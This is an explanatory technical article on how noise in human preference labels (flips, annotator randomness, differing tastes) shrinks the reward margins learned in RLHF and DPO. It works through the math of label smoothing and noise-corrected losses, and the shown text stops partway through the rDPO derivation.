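# How preference label noise shrinks learned reward margins

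## Comparisons, reward margins and the KL coefficient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fitting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people chose. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number. Engineers then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The comparisons are noisy because annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier choices. This noise can make the gap between two answers' scores too small even when the reward model ranks them correctly. Policy training balances that gap against a fixed-strength penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller gap means the policy changes less.

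### From votes to a margin

If seven of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B for the same prompt, and the other three prefer B, the odds in favour of A are 7 to 3. Under the standard model of preferences, A's reward exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of those odds, log(7/3), which is about 0.85.

The standard model is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, and divides through to get

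P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin, m. Solving for it gives m = log(P / (1 − P)), so a margin is a log-odds. An even split gives a margin of 0, nine to one gives 2.2, and ninety-nine to one gives 4.6. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess. A margin of 0.85 is equivalent to about 147 Elo points, the rating lead at which a player's expected score is 70%.

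To fit the rewards, engineers minimize a loss over the recorded comparisons. For one comparison with a chosen and a rejected answer, the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

For the ten votes above, the total loss is −7 log σ(m) − 3 log σ(−m). The seven votes push m up with a combined force of 7σ(−m), and the three push it down with 3σ(m). These forces balance where σ(m)/σ(−m) = 7/3, which again gives m = log(7/3). If all ten had chosen A, nothing would push m down, so the loss would keep falling as m grew, and only limits on training would keep the margin finite. One such limit is passing over the data only once, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as the most common practice.

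Real datasets rarely have ten votes on a pair. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that many contain only one comparison per prompt. The fitted margin, meaning the trained model's margin, therefore comes from pooling many similar pairs. Even ten votes on one pair would leave its margin uncertain. If seven of the ten favor one response, the 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%, which corresponds to margins from −0.4 to 2.1.

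The loss contains only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer changes no predicted probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and rewards for answers to different prompts can't be meaningfully compared.

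A margin in log-odds measures a difference in quality relative to how randomly people choose, so the same two answers get a smaller margin from more erratic annotators. This follows from the usual justification for the logistic curve, which Khorasani and colleagues set out. An annotator perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail) and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. If the errors are multiplied by a number T, the noise temperature, the choice probability becomes σ(m/T), where m is the true margin. Doubling both m and T leaves every choice probability unchanged, so only their ratio can be estimated from binary choices.

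### The KL penalty

Once there is a reward, the standard objective for the policy is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The expectation is over training prompts and answers that the policy generates. The reference model is the starting point for policy training, typically a model already trained to follow instructions. The number β is the KL coefficient.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the policy often writes answers the reference model would rarely write. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers, a policy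 that splits 70 to 30 has a divergence of about 0.08, and a policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 0.69. Log-ratios add up over tokens (the word fragments models process), so long answers can produce much larger values.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and leaves it less room to increase reward. The meaning of β varies between papers, however. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, multiply the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

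### PPO and DPO

The older method of optimizing this objective has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model and freeze it. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score is normally added at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty is applied at each token, as β times the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities.

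PPO limits the size of each update, but this does not replace the KL penalty. In the experiments of *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), PPO kept successive policies close together even in runs with a weak KL penalty that later overoptimized, meaning that the learned reward kept rising after it stopped tracking quality. Results were sensitive to the KL coefficient β, but a well-chosen value reliably controlled the drift. PPO is also only an approximate optimizer, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so a finite run may not reach the policy that maximizes the objective.

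Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does the job in one stage. For any reward function the objective has a best policy with a known formula, and one can turn the formula around to express the reward through the policy:

r(answer) = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when we subtract one reward from another, so the margin between A and B is β times the difference between their log-ratios. Substituting this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss lets the policy train directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The trained policy is also an implicit reward model, and anyone with the policy's and reference model's probabilities can compute its fitted margins.

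For the seven-to-three pair, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, whatever β is. With β = 1, the policy's odds of writing A over B should be 7/3 times the reference model's. With β = 0.1, a common value, the difference in log-ratios has to be 8.5, so the odds should be about 4,800 times the reference model's. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that this multiple should be the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. For a true tie the preference odds are 1, so the policy should keep the reference model's odds.

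Preference training is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the fully open Tülu 3 recipe as instruction tuning, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds of training.

### Ranking and scale

A reward model can rank two answers correctly but misjudge how much better one is than the other. The usual test of reward models, accuracy, measures only the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Dividing every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but it reduces a margin of 0.85 to 0.085 and the predicted share of annotators who prefer the higher-scoring answer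 from 70% to 52%.

Shrinking all rewards tenfold does change the policy objective, and it has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty ten times stronger. This is because one tenth of the reward minus β times the divergence is maximized by the same policy as the full reward minus 10β times the divergence. Suppose a reference model chooses evenly between A and B, and β is 0.1. The best policy writes A more than 99.9% of the time with the original margin, but only 70% of the time with the shrunken one. Both policies favor A because the ranking is unchanged, but how far they move from the reference model depends on the reward scale and β.

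*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes the same effect when the learning signal is multiplied by a factor α. Without a KL penalty, α changes only the speed and stability of training. If there is a penalty, α also multiplies its strength by 1/α, and changing the learning rate doesn't undo that. In the paper's simulations, training with α below 1 levelled off at a much lower reward.

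Small reward gaps can also slow training, separately from any effect on the final policy. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model barely separates the answers a policy is likely to write, reward rises very slowly, even when the model ranks those answers perfectly. They measure separation by the variance of the rewards, which falls by a factor of 100 when rewards shrink tenfold. Their experiments normalize rewards before comparing models, so the results reflect real differences in separation rather than differences in reward scale.

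Whether shrunken margins affect the policy depends partly on whether the learned rewards are normalized. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a constant standard deviation, which was natural in Atari games and simulated robotics, where there was no reference model to stay close to. Under a KL penalty, the same step replaces the fitted scale with another.

### Why annotators disagree

The three votes for answer B could have come from slips, from near-random choices between answers of similar quality, or from people who wanted something else.

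Slips include misread prompts, lapses of attention and wrong clicks. Theorists usually describe them with a flip rate, ε, which is the probability, below one half, that a recorded label is the reverse of the preference it should record. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model. Christiano and colleagues built a version of it into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. Under that assumption, even a far better answer is labeled as preferred only 95% of the time, and the log-odds in the labels never exceed about 2.9.

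Annotators are more likely to choose almost at random when two answers are close in quality, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for this. There is decent evidence for the effect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), human annotators agreed less when the systems they compared were similar in quality, and considerably more when the comparison covered only a strong, a middling and a weak system. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, and interprets this behavior as indecision.

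Asking the same person twice rules out stable differences in taste as a cause of disagreement. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to be sure that these two rates really differ, and some of the changed judgments may be ties rather than reversals, since the scale also offered "about the same". Still, the result suggests that much disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same tastes.

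Annotator heterogeneity is disagreement that arises because people want different things. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, class lapses and unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience as signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two datasets by hand and attributed over 75% of them to factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Its two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and an annotator could prefer either without making a mistake.

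A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single score shared by all annotators. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and unrestricted rewards, the model ranks answers by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda count from voting theory. For a single pair, ten annotators who each choose A 70% of the time imply the same margin, 0.85, as seven who always choose A and three who always choose B. If the three votes for B were misclicks, a correction that widens the margin brings it closer to the truth, but if three in ten users really do prefer B, the same correction overstates the preference for A.

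## How noisy labels change the fitted margin in theory

With unlimited labels on one pair of answers, the fitted margin would be the log-odds (logit) of q, the share of labels that favor answer A. Noise changes the fitted margin only by changing q. The effect of each kind of noise can therefore be found by calculating q from the clean probability p, the share of labels that would favor A without noise.

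Real datasets are too sparse for that, so a reward model pools similar pairs by computing rewards from features of the text. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression of the label on the difference between the two answers' features, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Statisticians have studied logistic regression with misrecorded outcomes for decades, and their results apply here.

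### Uniform flips

Let every label have the same probability ε of coming out reversed. A label can favor A because the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or because the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, the log-odds with noise differ from the log-odds without it. Putting p = σ(m) into the formula and taking the logit gives the new margin:

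fitted margin = log( ((1 − ε)e^m + ε) / (εe^m + 1 − ε) ).

For a pair where clean labels would favor A seven times in ten, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers A's share from 70% to 62% and the margin from 0.85 to 0.49. The same flip rate does more damage to larger margins:

| True margin | A's share, clean labels | A's share, ε = 0.2 | Fitted margin | Fitted / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
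| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 0.33 |

Flips pull every probability toward one half by the same proportion, since q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The logit is almost linear near one half, so small margins also shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here. Large margins shrink proportionally more because the logit is steeper near 0 and 1. For example, raising the true probability from 88% to 98% doubles the true margin from 2 to 4, but with flips the probability rises only from 73% to 79%, and the fitted margin grows by about a third of a unit.

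However good A is, its share of the labels can't exceed 1 − ε, so the fitted margin for a single pair can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). This ceiling is 1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2, 2.2 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01. Since ε is below one half, a larger true margin still gives a larger fitted one, so the flips can't reverse the order of two answers that annotators compare directly.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they misrecord whether patients responded to a treatment. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of controls respond, an odds ratio of 6. If the trial misrecorded one in five outcomes in each group, the rates would become 68% and 44%. The difference would shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε, from 40 points to 24. The odds ratio would fall to 2.7, and its logarithm would fall from 1.79 to 0.99.

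Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016), in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*, give a version of the formula above for logistic regression. It has one error rate for responses that are truly positive and another for those that are truly negative, and it reduces to the formula above when the two rates are equal. They warn that ignoring the errors can severely bias the coefficients toward zero. In a linear reward model the coefficients are the feature weights, so every margin computed from them shrinks too.

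A single error rate is often enough to describe noise in preference data, because swapping the two answers and reversing the label leaves the comparison unchanged. Suppose annotators wrongly reject the better answer 10% of the time when it is on the left and 30% of the time when it is on the right. If a coin toss decides the order, the labels behave as if the flip rate were 20%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general result of this kind, that asymmetric noise gives the same expected loss as symmetric noise.

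Lapses, in which annotators guess at random, fit the same formula with a flip rate of half the lapse rate. Perception researchers see the resulting ceiling when they plot the share of correct answers against the difficulty of a comparison. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a 5% lapse rate lowers the top of that curve to 97.5%, which corresponds to a margin ceiling of 3.7. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* notes that leaving lapses out of the model may bias the estimated slope, the counterpart of a reward model's scale.

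The ceiling on the fitted margin comes entirely from errors on obvious comparisons. If annotators err only when two answers are nearly tied, large margins shrink very little, whatever the average flip rate. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) shows a similar effect for a method that trains policies on comparisons without a reward model. Independent flips at rate ε multiply the expected learning signal by 1 − 2ε, but errors concentrated near ties leave clear comparisons with almost full weight. In Yu's experiments, independent flips at a rate of 25% made the method collapse, while near-tie errors at the same overall rate barely affected it. I'd therefore be wary of a flip rate quoted for a dataset without a breakdown by difficulty.

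### Noise temperature

When the true margin between responses A and B is m, annotators at noise temperature T choose A with probability σ(m/T), so the fitted margin is m/T. Im and Li (2025) define one of their two noise models this way in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (the other is uniform flips). Dividing the margin by T is the same as taking the T-th root of the odds of a correct label. For example, if annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, the odds are 9 to 1. At T = 2, the odds fall to the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and annotators label the pair correctly 75% of the time.

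This noise sets no upper limit on the fitted margin. A true margin of 20 at T = 2 gives a fitted margin of 10, and the share of labels favoring the better answer still approaches 100% as the gap widens. A Bradley-Terry model with every reward divided by T fits the noisy data perfectly, so calling the larger margins "true" requires an outside standard, such as the choices of careful annotators with plenty of time.

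If temperature varies across a dataset, it distorts the rewards as well as shrinking them. Suppose specialists label the coding prompts at T = 1 and hurried crowd workers label the poetry prompts at T = 3. The same true difference in quality then gets a margin three times as large in code as in poetry. At very high temperatures an annotator is just guessing, and a few such annotators in the workforce cap the fitted margin again.

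### Annotators who want different things

If annotators differ in taste, we can model their personal margins for the pair as normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Each annotator chooses A with probability equal to the logistic function of their own margin, and q is the average of these probabilities.

The average probability of choosing A falls below σ(m) because the logistic curve flattens at the top. An annotator with a margin of 2 chooses A 88% of the time. Two annotators with margins of 0 and 4 also have an average margin of 2, but they choose A 50% and 98% of the time, or 74% on average. Raising the margin from 2 to 4 adds only 10 percentage points, while lowering it from 2 to 0 subtracts 38.

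There is no exact simple formula for the average over a normal distribution, but there is a good approximation, which *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives in three steps:

1. Replace the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution that has the same slope at zero. This turns σ(x) into Φ(x√(π/8)), where Φ is the standard normal curve.
2. Average that curve over the spread of tastes. This step is exact, because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and it gives Φ(m / √(8/π + s²)).
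3. Convert back to a logistic curve.

The result is

fitted margin ≈ m / √(1 + πs²/8).

With s = 2 the divisor is 1.60, so a mean margin of 2 becomes 1.25, compared with 1.24 from numerical averaging. The approximation is a little worse at a mean margin of 4, where it gives 2.49 instead of 2.62. Medical statisticians use a near-identical formula for patients grouped by hospital. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) quote a version with 0.346 in place of π/8 (0.393) in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*.

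The shrinkage may vary between pairs, because s depends on how the two answers differ. Annotators may agree about which of two sums is correct but disagree widely about whether a joke suits the occasion. A reward model would then learn a smaller margin for the joke, even if the average annotator cared as much about the joke as about the sum.

This smaller margin is the right one for predicting what people will choose, unlike the margin left after label flips. Pavlou and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated patients in 100 medical centers. They fitted a model with an effect for each center, then predicted outcomes at new centers in two ways. Setting the center effect to zero, which amounts to using the larger, unshrunken coefficients, gave predictions that were too extreme. At the highest level of clustering, their calibration slope was 0.79 (1 is ideal, and lower values mean overconfidence).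 Averaging over the centers gave a slope of 0.98.

However, someone might want a reward to maximize average satisfaction rather than predict choices. The annotators' personal margins still average m, so that person could argue for m, the larger margin, if they were willing to compare strength of satisfaction between people. Binary labels from anonymous annotators aren't enough to decide between the two margins.

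Some kinds of heterogeneity among annotators look the same as error in the data. Suppose a fraction w of annotators have the opposite preference to everyone else, with margin −m instead of m. Since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), A's share of the labels is (1 − w)p + w(1 − p), where p = σ(m). This is the flip formula with w in place of ε. If each annotator labels a pair once, a 20% minority with reversed tastes produces the same data as a 20% flip rate, with the same ceiling of 1.39 on the fitted margin.

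It is also unclear where ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness ends and heterogeneity begins. Sun and colleagues derive the logistic curve from differences between annotators, each of whom is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias toward or against each answer. On that reading, the clean probability p already includes some disagreement over tastes, and s measures only the spread beyond it.

### Telling the sources apart

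Close comparisons give very little evidence of which kind of noise is present. Suppose one population has a flip rate of 0.2, a second has a temperature of 5/3 and a third has a spread of tastes of 2. In all three, a true margin of 0.5 becomes about 0.30, and a true margin of 1 becomes 0.57, 0.60 and 0.61 respectively. The cases differ noticeably only at large margins. A true margin of 4 becomes 1.32 under flips, 2.40 under temperature and 2.62 under heterogeneous tastes.

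Chatterjee and colleagues discuss the general form of this problem. The logistic curve is nearly straight between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, which correspond to margins of −2.2 and 2.2. In that range, flipped labels and a smaller coefficient both only make the line shallower, so one can't reliably estimate both the flip rate and the coefficient from noisy labels unless the data contain enough cases outside it. Their remedy is to estimate the error rates on a validation sample, a subset for which researchers know both the true and the recorded outcome, and then treat those rates as known in the main fit. Estimating the error rates and the coefficient together often gave nonsensical error rates, even in quite large samples.

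Psychologists use catch trials for a similar purpose, mixing in comparisons so easy that any error must be a lapse. For preference data, this would mean adding pairs in which one answer is plainly broken. The error rate on those pairs estimates the ceiling, though it would miss errors that happen only on harder prompts.

Disagreement with a reference standard is a poor substitute for either check. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked experts to compare the electronic structures of crystals. Of the votes they collected with their training labels, 21% disagreed with a standard numerical score, but a model that allowed for reversed labels estimated the share of actual mistakes at only about 5%. A flip rate of 21% implies a margin ceiling of 1.3, while a flip rate of 5% implies one of 2.9.

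Okabe and colleagues had further evidence that the experts were applying a standard of their own. Ten of them judged the same 200 pairs. If two experts departed from the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they would disagree with each other at a rate of e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁), which is 32% when both rates are 20%. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this formula predicts. This could be partly because everyone finds the same comparisons hard, so the researchers also accounted for difficulty before concluding that the experts shared a criterion.

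### Three answers on one scale

So far each pair has had its own margin, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so the margins depend on one another. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) explains that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities for two pairs among three answers determine the probability for the third pair. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 9 to 1.

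Flipped labels break this rule. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the flip rate is 0.2. Each neighboring pair has a true margin of 2, and flips reduce its odds to 2.68 to 1. By the rule, the odds for the outer pair should be the product of these, 7.2 to 1. But its labeled odds are only 3.74 to 1, because a flip rate of 0.2 caps the odds at 4 to 1. No set of three rewards can reproduce the labeled odds for all three pairs.

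The fit has to compromise. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins matches its recorded number. By symmetry the two neighboring margins are equal. Calling them a, the condition for the best answer is

σ(a) + σ(2a) = 0.728 + 0.789,

where the right-hand side is its share of the labels against each of the other two. The solution is a ≈ 0.79, which makes the outer margin about 1.58. That is above the ceiling of 1.39 for a single pair, so the ceiling does not apply to a reward model that links several answers.

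Both margins are now about 40% of their true values, the same shrinkage that a noise temperature of 2.5 would cause. Comparing the model's predictions with the noisy labels distinguishes flips from temperature. The model predicts that the better neighbor wins 68.8% of the labels, but it actually wins 72.8%. It also predicts that the best answer beats the worst 83.0% of the time, but the actual rate is 78.9%. A reward model that is underconfident on close pairs and overconfident on distant ones, relative to the noisy labels, therefore shows the pattern that uniform flips would leave.

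The same arithmetic applies to answers that are never compared directly. Suppose true reward rises by 2 for each unit of some feature, and two thirds of the comparisons are between answers one unit apart and the rest two units apart. Fitting a single weight to that feature gives 0.79 per unit instead of 2.

The result also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they never compare the outer pair, the model can fit both neighboring margins exactly, at 0.99 each, and the implied outer margin rises to 1.97. Each additional neighbor in the chain adds its own margin, so the implied margin between the two ends can grow without limit.

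This can even put answers in the wrong order. For example, four answers might have true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. Annotators compare the best answer only with the worst, the second-best only with the third, and the third with the worst. At a flip rate of 0.2, the best answer's lead of 4 over the worst shrinks to 1.3. The second-best answer's lead of 3 over the worst is the sum of two steps of 1.5, each of which shrinks to 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The fitted model therefore ranks the second-best answer first, even with unlimited data.

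Flips can't reverse the order of the fitted rewards when all pairs are compared equally often. In that case, they change each answer's average win rate from w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which preserves the order of the win rates, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by win rate. Real preference datasets are rarely so balanced. A uniform noise temperature T can't reverse the order however often each pair is compared, because dividing all the rewards by T fits every pair exactly.

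### Limited data and memorized flips

These formulas all assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, noise also makes the fitted margins less certain. Yu notes that independent flips weaken the signal in each comparison without reducing its variance. For two answers of similar quality, the number of labels needed to tell which is better therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.8 at a flip rate of ε = 0.2.

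*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 simulated labels, drawn once from a Bradley-Terry model and then held fixed. Of these, 33.6% differed from the label a noiseless judge would have given. The results still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely than with noiseless labels. The authors suggest the noise needs more samples to average out. Their noise is the ordinary randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiment tests the effect of finite data and not how extra label flips shrink the margin.

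Im and Li prove that, with enough samples from two well-separated clusters of examples, the ranking error rate stays near zero until the label flip rate approaches one half. They count an error only when a margin has the wrong sign, so the theorem doesn't rule out severe shrinkage in the margins.

A more serious limit is memorization. When a dataset has one label per pair, it records a single winner instead of the share q, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin in favor of the labeled winner grows, whether or not the label is correct. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can therefore learn large margins in favor of the better answer where the label is right and the worse one where it is wrong. For pairs with a true margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, about 27% of the labels favor the worse answer. Memorizing the labels makes the training margins grow, which is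 the opposite of what the formulas predict. Margins on new pairs then depend on how the model generalizes.

Training for a single pass over the data offers some protection against memorizing noisy labels. Each batch contains pairs the model hasn't trained on, so on average its updates reduce the loss for the whole population of comparisons, which pushes the model toward the shrunken margins. The protection is weaker with several passes, or when the same answers appear in many pairs.

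Early stopping and penalties on large weights also limit memorization. Im and Li analyze only a finite number of training steps because practitioners often stop early to avoid overfitting. But these measures also shrink margins when every label is clean. Suppose a pair has a true margin of 2. With clean labels, its fitted margin is 1 if training stops when the margin is halfway to its true value. With a flip rate of 0.2, the fitted margin is 0.99 after training to convergence. To attribute a small margin to label noise, researchers have to compare it with the margin from clean labels under the same training schedule and regularization.

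## How label smoothing and noise-corrected losses change the margin in theory

Some modified losses designed to make preference training robust to wrong labels shrink the reward margin further, others restore the value that clean labels would give, and others leave its size undetermined.

Most label-smoothed and noise-corrected losses are built from the standard Bradley-Terry loss, L(z) = −log σ(z), where z is the model's margin between the recorded winner and the recorded loser of a comparison. The algebra is the same for reward models and DPO.

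A loss's minimizing margin is the margin z that the model would learn from unlimited labels for a pair, with a share q of them favoring answer A. Its gradient weight is how fast the loss on a single label falls as z grows, which determines how strongly that label pushes z upward. For the standard loss, the weight is σ(−z), the probability the model gives to the opposite label. It is close to 1 when the model strongly favors the opposite label and close to 0 when it strongly favors the given one.

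The example throughout is a pair with a true margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2. Clean labels would favor A 88.1% of the time, but the recorded labels favor it 72.8% of the time. The standard loss therefore reaches its minimum at a margin of 0.99.

### Label smoothing

Training as if each label were wrong with probability α gives the loss

(1 − α) L(z) + α L(−z).

Chowdhury and colleagues credit this version of DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO, or cDPO. They add that another group has trained reward models with the same loss.

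Averaged over many labels, smoothing replaces the share q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q), so the minimizing margin is

logit( (1 − α)q + α(1 − q) ).

This is the flip formula with α in place of ε and the noisy share in place of the clean one. Smoothing therefore has the same effect on the margin as a second round of flips. At α = 0.2, it lowers A's share in the example from 72.8% to 63.7% and the margin from 0.99 to 0.56. Flipping and smoothing at 0.2 each are equivalent to a single flip rate of 0.32, which would cap the margin of any single pair at 0.75.

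With label smoothing, the gradient weight is σ(−z) − α, the standard weight minus a constant. It reaches zero where σ(z) = 1 − α, and beyond that point a label for A pushes A's margin down. Smoothing therefore limits the margin on a memorized label to log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.1, whereas the standard loss would keep pushing it up without end. If the model memorizes a wrong label, the margin stops at the same distance on the wrong side.

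That stopping point can be justified when a single label is the only evidence. Suppose one answer is always better and 20% of labels name the wrong one. Someone who sees one label and has no other information should be 80% sure that the recorded winner is the better answer, which is what a model smoothed at 0.2 predicts. But when the model also pools many similar pairs, their labels already disagree because of the flips, so smoothing accounts for the same errors twice.

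Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, give a different argument for smoothing, which is that it reduces variance. They treat one label as an estimate of the average gradient that many labels on the same pair would give. Without smoothing, the estimate is right on average but varies with the label. At α = ½ both possible labels give the same gradient, which removes the variation but also any information about which response won. The smoothing rate with the lowest expected squared error is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.40 when the share q is 72.8% and zero for a unanimous pair. The argument is strongest for small datasets, because the variation between labels averages out as a dataset grows but the error from smoothing doesn't.

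Since q is unknown for a pair with one label, Huang and colleagues group comparisons by the model's confidence and estimate α for each group as the rate at which the model's predictions have disagreed with the labels. They prove that the predicted probability of the favored answer then settles at q² + (1 − q)², the chance that two independent labels on the pair would agree. A margin that would have been M under the standard loss becomes log cosh M, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine.

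In the example, this adaptive smoothing reduces the margin from 0.99 to 0.42. It never removes more than log 2, or about 0.69, so a margin of 4 falls only to 3.3. A margin of 0.5 falls to 0.12. Adaptive smoothing therefore shrinks the margins of close comparisons proportionally more than those of clear ones, whereas a constant smoothing rate does the reverse.

### A flip rate inside the probability

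One can also build the flips into the model's prediction of the recorded label, by applying the flip formula to σ(z). The loss is minus the logarithm of the resulting probability:

−log( (1 − ε) σ(z) + ε σ(−z) ).

Statisticians call a weighted average of this kind a mixture, so this is the mixture likelihood. The margin z now describes the preference before any flip. The loss is lowest where the predicted share of recorded labels, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), equals the actual share q. Solving for the clean probability gives

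σ(z) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For the example this is (0.728 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.881, so the fitted margin is 2, the true value.

The mixture loss resembles smoothing because both combine σ(z) and σ(−z) with weights 1 − ε and ε, but smoothing averages their logarithms, while the mixture takes the logarithm of their average. By Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is never lower than the mixture loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound this way. At z = 2 and ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss is 0.53 and the mixture loss is 0.32. An upper bound can have its minimum at a different margin from the loss it bounds, and here the smoothed loss has its minimum at 0.56 instead of 2.

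The mixture's gradient weight is the standard weight multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)σ(z) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)).

This factor is close to zero when the model's margin strongly contradicts the label. With ε = 0.2, a label that contradicts a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.99 under the standard loss, so training in effect treats it as a probable flip. The weight peaks at 0.33, for labels that the margin contradicts only mildly. The low weight on strong contradictions protects a good model from wrong labels, but it could also make a confident early mistake hard to correct. When the model agrees with a memorized label, the gradient shrinks but never reverses, so the mixture sets no finite limit on that margin.

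Christiano and colleagues used an early noise-corrected loss in their 2017 reward model. They allowed for random answers by setting the choice probability to 0.05 + 0.9σ(z), which is the mixture with a flip rate of 0.05. They also rescaled the learned rewards, so the correction could change the relative spacing of rewards but not the overall scale that reached the policy. To deal with memorization, they separately penalized large weights, tuning the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

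### rDPO

Robust DPO, or rDPO, comes from Chowdhury and colleagues. Its loss is

( (1 − ε) L(z) − ε L(−z) ) / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, this is four thirds of the standard loss for the recorded label minus one third of the standard loss for the reversed label. The subtraction cancels the effect of flips on average. To see how, take a comparison whose clean label would give margin z:

1. With probability 1 − ε the label survives, and the loss is the formula above.
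2. With probability ε it flips, and the loss is the same formula with z and −z exchanged.
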